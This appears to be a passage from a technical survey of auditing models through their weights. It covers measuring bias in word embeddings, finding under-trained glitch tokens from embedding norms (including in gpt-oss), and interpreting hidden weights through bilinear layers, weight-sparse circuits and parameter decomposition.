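If embeddings summarise their corpus, embeddings trained on text from different periods should reflect how those periods differed. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this using separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990. They measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to words for women than to words for men, and compared the results with US census data.

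An occupation's bias score was related to the share of women in it in every decade. On average, occupations were closer to the words for men, but this gap narrowed between the 1950s and the 1990s as more women entered the occupations. A single straight line for all decades explained 23.6% of the variation in the bias scores, and adding a separate term for each year raised this only to 29.8%, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1910 as in 1990. But about three quarters of the variation was unexplained, so the vectors could not show how many women were in a particular job. The relation was weaker for Asian Americans, whose share of each occupation in the census explained 6.5% of the variation in recent vectors.

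Stereotypes account for some of the gender bias in the vectors that census figures don't explain. Garg and colleagues compared the vectors with ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with women or men. When an occupation's rating was more extreme than the census figures would predict, its vector's gender association usually was too, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two deviations. They caution that books and newspapers from 1910 may not represent what most people thought at the time.

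A correlation with the census still doesn't prove that particular texts caused the bias. Brunet and colleagues tested for a causal link by removing articles from the corpus. They defined an article's contribution to the bias as the effect size with the article minus the effect size without it. Retraining the vectors for every article would take far too long, so they estimated the contributions with a formula for how the best-fitting vectors shift when the counts change slightly. When they removed whole groups of articles and retrained, the estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the real changes.

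One of their corpora was twenty years of the *New York Times*, where the test for science and arts gave an effect size of 1.14. The articles that contributed most to it were mainly about male scientists and engineers, including obituaries. An article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy was among those that reduced it most. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. The researchers used GloVe to choose the 10,000 articles that contributed most, less than 1% of the corpus. Removing them lowered the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11 even in word2vec vectors.

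This is strong evidence that the vectors reflect the text, but it also reveals a weakness in the test. Removing just 0.07% of the articles reversed the effect in the GloVe vectors. Rare words occur so few times that a handful of articles can change their vectors substantially, and each test word counts equally towards the score. The rarest words in these lists were "astronomy" and "hers". The score could therefore be near zero even if the rest of the newspaper is biased. The score also varies between training runs on the same text, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for the *New York Times*, which is more than enough to hide the effect of a typical article.

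Tracing a bias to its sources in this way requires the corpus, so it is weight-assisted. The association test requires only the vectors and word lists.

### Word lists and debiased vectors

The result can depend on which words are in those lists. The unpleasant words in the test of African-American and European-American names include "jail", "divorce" and "poverty", and the pleasant ones include "diploma" and "vacation". A corpus that often mentioned poverty among African Americans could therefore produce the same effect as one that expressed dislike of them. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the usual lists for being short and notes that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. Caliskan and colleagues also had to leave out several African-American names because they were too rare in the corpus.

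Attempts to remove the bias show another limit. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten differences, such as "she" minus "he", into a single gender direction $g$. For words that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

and rescaled the result to length 1. Afterwards "nurse" is equally close to both words of a pair like "she" and "he", once a further step has made the pair itself symmetrical.

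Suppose the first of three coordinates is the gender direction, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "captain" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The correction removes the gender component and rescales each vector to length 1, which gives (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine of "nurse" is still 0.8 with "receptionist" but 0 with "captain", so anyone who knows that "nurse" was on the female side before the correction can guess that "receptionist" was too.

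Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in real vectors after two debiasing methods. The gender information was still recoverable from the distances between supposedly neutral words. An auditor who checked only the gender direction would conclude that the vectors were free of gender bias.

### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

Most people who worry about biased word vectors are concerned with how a system will use them. In a very simple system, the bias directly affects the output. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is, as measured by its vector. A review would get a higher rating if the actors it mentions had European-American names.

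Applications built on word vectors add layers and training data, which can strengthen a bias in the vectors, cancel it or introduce a new one. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared scores on the association test with unequal error rates in finished applications, across several tasks and languages. The two rose together only in very restricted settings. Often there was no relation, and sometimes a higher score went with less bias in the application. They still recommend the test for studying human texts, but not for measuring the bias of a model.

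However, the comparison may have mixed up different biases, since a test for bias about careers won't necessarily predict errors on other subjects. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but weak or absent for detecting hate speech.

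Matching the test to the application can also exaggerate how well the two agree. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of bias inside a language model that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both were measured on the same dataset. With a different dataset for the internal measure, the correlation disappeared, and the internal measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. It seems that vectors can give a useful warning about a particular task if the auditor knows the task in advance, but can't show that a model is fair in general.

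### Word vectors in current language models

Nearly all of these results are about *static* embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. Current language models still use a table of such vectors, but only as their first layer. Later layers compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "bank" has different vectors in sentences about rivers and about loans. These contextual vectors are activations, so testing them for bias requires running the model on chosen sentences. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites studies that also found social biases in the contextual vectors of earlier models such as ELMo and BERT.

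*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) points out that the cosine is less reliable for contextual vectors because they tend to lie in a narrow range of directions. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, raises their cosine to 0.9 without changing the difference between them. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before the association test to spread them more evenly across directions.

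Researchers continue to use the test on newer models, with mixed results. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applied it to emoji with different skin tones. Embeddings from some models associated lighter tones with the more positive words, while those from the open-weight Gemma and Llama families associated darker tones with them. A bias found in one model may therefore run in the opposite direction in another.

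*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used two recent embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, to compare 20 job advertisements in assertive language with 20 in cooperative language. The assertive advertisements were more strongly associated with male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The study's main experiments measured how chat models behave in recruitment. Because the embedding models were separate from these chat models, the paper treats the vectors as indirect evidence that cannot establish what caused the chat models' behaviour.

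## Token vectors that show what a model was not trained on

The table of vectors in a language model's first layer can also expose a training mistake. Some of the vectors represent pieces of text that hardly occurred in the training data, so training never gave them useful values. These vectors often have an unusual length or direction, which an auditor can look for without running the model.

### How unused tokens enter the vocabulary

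Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector for each token. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Developers usually choose the vocabulary before they train the model, with a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes as tokens and counts how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side in a sample of text. It then adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, joins that pair wherever it occurs in the sample, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, and rare words remain split into several.

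The sample used to build the tokenizer doesn't have to resemble the text the model later trains on, and a string can get its own token by being frequent in just one place. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found an example in StarCoder2, a model for computer code whose developers published the tokenizer's data. A single file of solutions to a word game had produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect.

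Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. To build the token " practitioner" (many tokens begin with a space), it first had to build " practition". The tokenizer almost never uses this fragment, because in normal text it merges the fragment into the longer token. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports that " practition" occurred in only 13 of 20,610 files from a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, in misspellings, words broken across lines and rare forms such as "practitioning".

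### What training does to an unused vector

An input vector affects the model's output only when its token appears in the text, so at every other step its gradient is zero. Many developers also use *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that shrinks weights slightly at every step. In a common version, one update is

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $g$ the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, a vector loses 0.01% of its length at each step in which its token is absent. After 10,000 such steps,

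$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

so 37% of the length remains. After 50,000 steps it is less than 1%. A token that appears every 100 steps loses only 1% of its length between appearances, while one that appears every 10,000 steps loses 63%. The length can therefore be a rough record of how often a token occurred.

A language model's last layer stores a vector for each token, which the model uses to score that token as the next one. Training updates these vectors by the same rule as the class vectors of an image classifier, with each token as a class. A token that never occurs in the training data is never the correct answer, so every prediction during training pushes its vector slightly away from the activations that enter the last layer. The vectors of all unused tokens receive similar pushes and end up pointing in similar directions.

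Some models use a single table for both input and output vectors. In these models, an unused token's vector changes at every training step even though the token never appears in the input, so the vector isn't necessarily short.

### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how Rumbelow and Watkins came across such tokens in January 2023. They were sorting the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open-weight model with the same tokenizer, into clusters of related words. The same strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing near the centres of the clusters.

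*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* reports that many of these tokens had vectors among the closest to the average of all 50,257. The paper's first guess, that these tokens had the shortest vectors, was wrong. That failure makes sense for GPT-2, which uses one table for input and output.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 models to repeat the strings, the replies included evasions, insults and unrelated words. Researchers now call such strings *glitch tokens*. In a later example from the blogger Willison, GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

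Several of the strings are usernames. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces them to a leaderboard for a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. Willison notes that the user behind " davidjl" had posted there 163,477 times. The text used to build the tokenizer probably included the forum or copies of its leaderboard, so the names appeared often enough to become tokens, and the model's training data probably left most of this text out. OpenAI published neither dataset, so this is an inference from the vocabulary and the model's behaviour.

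The counts in *Glitch Token Catalog* mostly support the view that glitch tokens are ones the model rarely or never saw in training, since most of the known ones were rare or absent in the recreated training data. But one of them, a full stop followed by an opening bracket, occurred in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, often in Wikipedia references. The catalogue suggests that GPT-2 learned to ignore tokens that are little help in predicting the text after them. If so, a token's odd behaviour does not prove that it was missing from the data.

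### A test across many models

Land and Bartolo turned these observations into a procedure. For models with separate tables, they rank tokens by the length of the input vector, shortest first. For models with a shared table, they need a set $R$ of tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as reserved placeholders or bytes that valid text cannot contain. They average the vectors of these tokens,

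$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} u_i$$

and rank all other tokens by how closely their vectors point in the direction of $u_{\text{ref}}$.

Up to this point, the method needs only the weights and the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo then run the model to test the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They use repetitive prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token with high probability. If a token's probability stays below 1% in all the prompts, they count it as confirmed to be under-trained.

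The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Shared table | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | No | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | No | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | No | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | No | 2,966 | 2,450 |
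| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Yes | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Yes | 5,117 | 800 |

The four models at the top have vocabularies of almost the same size but very different numbers of confirmed tokens. GPT-NeoX has the fewest, and its developers built its tokenizer from the same dataset they trained the model on. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training data and has many more. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and its confirmed tokens include " SolidGoldMagikarp". Oddly, GPT-2 itself passed the test on that token.

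But a mismatch between the two datasets can't explain everything. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens. For Qwen1.5, more than 80% of the tested tokens failed, so some tokens outside the 2% that Land and Bartolo tested would probably fail too.

The best evidence for the method comes from OLMo, because its training data is public. Land and Bartolo compared their indicators with the number of times each token occurred in the first pass through the data. The two were strongly related over ten orders of magnitude, so the vectors reflected the frequency of common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens instead of the top 2%, and confirmed 191 tokens. The top 2% had given 175 (178 in their table for all models), so testing only those tokens missed few.

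Prompting can also fail where the weights give the right answer. Jamba, another language model, has a special token that marks the start of a text. The token's vectors show clearly that it occurred in training, but the model never gave it a probability above about one in a hundred million, because training used the token only as input and never as a token to predict.

Conversely, some markers that Land and Bartolo expected to be unused had vectors that looked trained. They suspect that these markers appear as ordinary text in guides and code about language models, and that the tokenizers did not distinguish this text from the real markers. The vectors were therefore evidence of possible contamination in the training data, which a list of the intended datasets would not show.

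What a vector's length indicates depends on the training code. GPT-NeoX's code applied weight decay only to the weights in use at a given step, so the vectors of unused tokens stayed short but did not approach zero. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, and the lengths of its input vectors could not be used to identify unused tokens. OLMo v1.7 was trained with decay on its input vectors, and those of unused tokens were close to zero. Developers often do not document how they apply weight decay, so an auditor may not know which case applies.

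Developers can use the same check to improve a tokenizer. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two small models whose tokenizers shared 90% of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the rest with sequences of several words, the other with ordinary word parts. The researchers added dummy tokens that never occurred in the data and looked for real tokens with similar vectors. The tokenizer with the longer sequences produced far fewer of these matches. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens in finished models by splitting the text differently, without changing the weights.

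### Spam in the vocabulary of gpt-oss

Land and Bartolo could also test closed models that share a tokenizer with an open one, by using the open model's weights to choose the strings. In August 2025, OpenAI provided a better opportunity by publishing the weights of two models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's.

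That vocabulary was already known for its spam. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found that more than 40% of the vocabulary's Chinese tokens longer than two characters refer to pornography or online gambling. A comment under *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* describes the older GPT-4 vocabulary as very clean by comparison.

The 2025 paper also estimates how common such material was in the training data. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings first, so a token's position in the vocabulary is a clue to its frequency. The paper tested this on two public datasets, then estimated that web pages related to one such token made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. But the position reflects frequency in the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ greatly from the training data, as the Reddit usernames show. The model's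 weights might show whether these tokens occurred in training.

In September 2025, fi-le's blog post *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* measured the length of every vector in a gpt-oss model's embedding table. About 936 tokens had very short vectors, around 2 in length. Nearly all of these tokens were reserved placeholders or bytes that do not occur in valid text, so they reveal little about what OpenAI left out of the data. The longest vectors had lengths above 200. Many belonged to English tokens that are common in general or in code and reasoning, such as " accordingly" and " code". Others belonged to Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites.

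The long vectors were unexpected, because rare spam should have had short ones. Their length did not settle whether the phrases had occurred in training, so fi-le tested five OpenAI models, two of them gpt-oss and three from the GPT-5 family, on the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors. The prompts asked each model to translate each token into English and name its language, four times per token. A model receives such a phrase as a single token, without the characters inside it. If it repeatedly translates the phrase correctly, the token almost certainly occurred in its training data.

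All five models recognised the name of a Chinese military website every time. They recognised an explicit phrase about watching videos at least half the time, but there were some lottery phrases that none of them ever translated. The evidence about GPT-5 comes entirely from these answers, because its weights are secret. The vectors of gpt-oss, which may differ from GPT-5's, only helped to choose which tokens to try.

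The phrases don't establish that OpenAI trained its models on adult websites, because neither the weights nor the answers show where they came from. Readers on the technology forum Hacker News objected that the phrases also appear in spam, on hacked websites and in the subtitles of pirated films. Code repositories on GitHub contain them too, including in blocklists for content filters. The number of GitHub search results for a phrase correlated with the number of correct answers (0.448), which is consistent with GitHub being the source. But fi-le accepts that phrases with many GitHub results may just be more common across the internet.

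### Other explanations for the lengths

The blogger thought weight decay had shrunk the short vectors, but a Hacker News reader called zaptrem pointed out that developers commonly exempt embeddings from decay. OpenAI's description of the training does not mention whether this was done. Without decay, the vectors of unused tokens would have kept their starting values, which may have been small. These tokens were probably unused under either explanation, since most are placeholders or invalid bytes.

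A further idea in the analysis is to use the formula to estimate the number of training steps from the vectors' remaining length, assuming decay did shrink them. In the example above, a vector at 37% of its starting length would indicate 10,000 steps. The estimate requires the learning rate, the strength of the decay and the starting length, and it is invalid if OpenAI exempted the embeddings from decay.

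Readers also asked whether gpt-oss shares one table between input and output, which would make the lengths harder to interpret. The weight counts in its model card show that it uses two separate tables. A table with 201,088 tokens and 2,880 numbers per token has about 0.58 billion weights, and OpenAI gives 1.16 billion, twice as many, for input and output together.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scores each vector in gpt-oss-120b's output table by rotating it and adding up the absolute values of its coordinates, so short vectors score low. The average score was 9.95. Reserved placeholders scored about 0.63, and a dense group of Chinese gambling and lottery spam phrases scored about 0.87. In the embedding table, however, fi-le had found phrases of the same kind among the longest vectors.

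Frequency alone cannot explain both results, because in ordinary training on text the model also has to predict almost every token it reads, so a phrase is equally common for both tables. Something else must have affected the vector lengths in at least one table. This supports another reader's comment that several influences affect length and that separating them would require controlled experiments.

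Miyashita presents the score as a way to find glitch tokens, and the lowest-scoring tokens included one that Chinese, Japanese and Korean users had already reported. But the proposed cutoff flags 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss-120b, and Miyashita has not yet tested how many cause problems. Some may be rare words.

The same paper contains a more doubtful inference about training data from a model's weights. Miyashita looked for the main directions in the output table of Gemma-2-2B and listed the tokens that lie furthest along each one. The tokens in the most tightly grouped set were spelled with the long s (ſ), which English printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Google's training data contained a lot of historical text.

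Old books may instead have been rare in the training data but included in the tokenizer's sample. Output vectors of unused tokens also point in similar directions, and Land and Bartolo found many tokens with a long s among the under-trained ones in earlier Gemma models. Miyashita's analysis does not distinguish between the two explanations, but prompting Gemma to repeat the tokens would be a simple first test.

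## Reading the hidden layers of a network

Each vector in a language model's first and last layers is labelled by the token it belongs to. The weights between those layers connect neurons that have no such labels, and most of the network's computation happens there. If a deep network has learned a shortcut like the hospital tag, much of the evidence of it is probably in these hidden weights.

### Why hidden weights are hard to interpret

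Hidden-layer weights are hard to interpret mainly because they lack context. In an image network, the weights of the first layer multiply red, green and blue pixel values, so researchers can display them as small pictures. A weight in a deeper layer might connect neuron 89 to neuron 345, and it means little until researchers find out what both neurons respond to.

*Visualizing Weights* suggests labelling neurons with artificial images generated by feature visualisation, a technique Wong and colleagues also used. The images serve as rough variable names. The same technique can show what a neuron's incoming weights detect at each position. For one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the pictures showed car windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This is weight-assisted analysis because it involves running the network.

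A neuron's name can also be incomplete, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both wheels and dog faces, a large weight on it could matter for either. A common explanation, called *superposition*, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons. There are also too many weights to check one by one, so researchers usually look at the largest and ignore the many small ones, and nobody knows how much of the computation they miss.

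The effect of a weight also depends on the input. Suppose $x$ measures how much more fine texture there is on the left of an image region than on the right. Neuron A has a weight of 1 on $x$, neuron B has a weight of −1, and each outputs zero if its weighted input is negative. A third neuron adds their activations. If $x$ is 3, A outputs 3 and B outputs 0. If $x$ is −3, A outputs 0 and B outputs 3. The total is 3 in both cases, so the third neuron detects a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on.

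One natural way to summarise the path from $x$ to the third neuron is to multiply the weights along each route and add the products. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. Here the sum is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which suggests that texture has no influence. The article reports the same cancellation in InceptionV1's real boundary detectors. Expanded weights work better when the routes do not cancel. For example, they showed that another neuron responds to an absence of colour in the centre of a region.

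### Relations between attributes in a face classifier

Calculating the effect of the weights separately for each image avoids the cancellation. In the example, the effect of $x$ on the third neuron is 1 when $x$ is 3, and −1 when $x$ is −3. Zhang and colleagues, whose face classifier hardly changed its score for "lipstick" when they masked the mouth, used this idea to look for dataset bias.

The classifier estimated 40 attributes in photos from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity pictures. For each training image, the researchers approximated the score of attribute $i$ as

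$$Y_i \approx v_i \cdot x + \beta_i$$

where $x$ is the list of activations in an early layer and $\beta_i$ is a constant. The list $v_i$ contains the gradient of the score for that image, restricted to the activations that matter most for the attribute. The cosine between $v_i$ and $v_j$ is near 1 if the network uses the same evidence for both attributes, and near 0 if it uses unrelated evidence.

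The researchers then labelled 597 pairs of attributes by hand. They marked black hair and smiling as unrelated, for example, since one should depend on the hair and the other on the mouth. They counted a pair as a conflict if its cosines differed strongly from those typical of its label. A conflict also predicts which images the network will get wrong. If the network links two unrelated attributes, it should make mistakes on faces that have only one of them.

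The predictions were also correct for networks trained on unaltered data, so the method found flaws that nobody had planted. For the five strongest conflicts in the CelebA network, accuracy fell from 73.8% on ordinary test images to 40.2% on images where the method predicted failure, a drop of 33.6 percentage points. A simpler method, which looked for rare combinations of labels in the training data, found a drop of only 13.7 points. On a dataset of outdoor and indoor scenes, however, the advantage was small (29.7 points against 27.5 for the top 40 predictions).

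Error rates alone would not have revealed some of these problems. The error rates for "lipstick" and "double chin" were 8.1% and 4.5%, below the average of 11.1%, but both attributes were among the four with the strongest conflicts.

Zhang and colleagues also trained 70 networks on data they had deliberately biased by removing images in which two chosen attributes disagreed. The conflict usually grew as they removed more images, but by very different amounts for different pairs of attributes. A slight imbalance between "heavy make-up" and "pointy nose" affected the networks strongly, while imbalances between "male" and "oval face" had little effect. The strength of a conflict is therefore a poor measure of how biased the data is.

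Besides the training images, the method depends on people's opinions about which attributes belong together. The researchers labelled heavy make-up as positively related to attractiveness, which another auditor might call a bias. They were unsure about other pairs, such as rosy cheeks and lipstick. They suggest leaving out any pair without a trustworthy answer, though a flaw in an omitted pair can go unnoticed.

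### Bilinear layers

Developers can also choose an architecture that makes the weights easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks with *bilinear* layers, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums. If neuron $a$ has the weight lists $w_a$ and $v_a$, its activation is

$$(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top (w_a v_a^\top)\, x$$

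The matrix $w_a v_a^\top$ has one entry for every pair of inputs. An output, such as the score for the digit 5, adds up the neurons with weights $u_a$, so it equals $x^\top Q x$ with

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a u_a\,(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top)$$

Averaging each matrix with its mirror image makes $Q$ symmetric and changes no output, because $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular patterns $q_i$ of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a number $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue:

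$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

An input that resembles a pattern or its negative raises the score if the pattern's eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. This formula is exact for every input, unlike expanded weights or the approximation for single images. Permutation symmetry is no longer a problem, since reordering the neurons only changes the order of the terms in $Q$.

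For a small example, take one neuron with weight lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) and $u_a = 1$, so that the output is $x_1 x_2$. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2$$

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the terms are 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. If both are 1, the terms are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. One positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size therefore indicate a layer that responds only when two things occur together.

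Pearce and colleagues found nearly this structure in a small language model trained on children's stories. One feature in its fourth layer makes positive words such as "good" more likely after a negation. The feature has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, and it requires both a negation and a feature that would otherwise promote negative words. The researchers chose this example by hand.

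In classifiers of handwritten digits, the patterns can be displayed as images. The leading ones for the digit 5 resembled its horizontal top stroke in different positions. But in networks trained without regularisation, the leading patterns emphasised stray pixels, many at the edge of the image. The patterns looked more like digits when the researchers added random noise to the training images. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, also found that noise and weight decay made the features easier to interpret.

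The stray pixels are a sign of overfitting, and Pearce and colleagues checked that they affect the network's answers. Using only the weights, they built a faint mask for the outer pixels, which are active in less than 1% of the images. Adding this mask to test images lowered accuracy more than adding a shuffled version of it. The researchers did not plant the flaw, although they had left out the regularisation that would have reduced it. This is one of the clearest cases of finding a training mistake from the weights alone in a network with hidden neurons, but the network was tiny.

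Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge to work out the hidden rule behind a classifier's training labels. An image was labelled "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and the eigenvector with its one large positive eigenvalue showed the target picture. They could not apply the method to the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

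The main limitation for an auditor is that the developer has to choose bilinear layers before training. These layers seem to reduce performance little, if at all. In Pearce and colleagues' language-model tests, they did as well as the usual layers for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. But even with bilinear layers, an auditor doesn't know what the inputs and outputs of a layer deep inside a network represent. To interpret them in the language models, Pearce and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into simpler features. This step requires data, so the analysis did not rely on weights alone.

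### Training with most weights at zero

Another way to simplify a network is to remove most of its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

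The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of neurons and connections that can do the task while every other neuron is fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text with the same overall accuracy.

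The string-closing circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes their type, with positive values for double marks and negative values for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Analysing a circuit that closes Python lists revealed a flaw. A flat list ends with one closing bracket, and a nested list may need two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In a simplified example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two among 40 give only 0.05, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one, and the circuit may then predict too few closing brackets.

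Gao and colleagues worked out the model's method of counting and predicted from it that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, even with all its other connections restored, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Nobody had planted the flaw, which may or may not reflect the kinds of lists in the training data.

The discovery was weight-assisted, since the researchers needed examples of the task to isolate the circuit. They think the string circuit could be found without examples, because its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The parts of the list circuit have 283, plus another 1,217 for components left out of the description, and the researchers expect it would be hard to trace from the weights alone. Each circuit also took a researcher about a day.

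Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best dense models, and had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model to imitate the activations of an existing dense one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the wrong mark.

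### Explanations of single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may matter in other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether one short description can cover everything a weight is used for. The researchers set a weight to zero, ran the model on a large amount of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model was then given these passages, but not the weight itself, and wrote up to 100 candidate rules in Python for when the weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

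They scored each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the remaining places account for 10%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the remaining places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

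The study covered a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small open-weight dense model. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column shows the results of the strictest test, in which the rule had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
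|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models kept about 40% or more of their passing rules from the first column to the last, while the dense models kept about 10% or less. Most of the dense models' apparent explanations therefore did not hold reliably on new text. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since nearly all the rules used only a token and its immediate neighbours. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

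A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. The study explains ordinary behaviour and does not report an unknown flaw, but it shows how a neuron's label can hide differences between its weights. In the model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron responded to numbers, but its nine incoming weights had separate roles, such as handling one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

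### Splitting ordinary weights into components

Since single weights in dense models rarely have a simple explanation, some researchers look for a better way to divide them up. *Parameter decomposition* writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part of the weight matrix responds to one pattern, $V_c$, in the incoming activations and adds one pattern, $U_c$, to the outgoing ones. A matrix can be split into such parts in infinitely many ways. The method searches for a split in which the parts add up to the original weights and the model needs only a few of them for any one token.

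Switching off any combination of the unneeded parts should also leave the output unchanged. Suppose one part raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would wrongly count these two as unused. Removing just one of them changes the score, which shows the mistake. There are too many combinations to test, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tried random ones. That method and its predecessor recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but researchers had not yet applied them to a whole language model.

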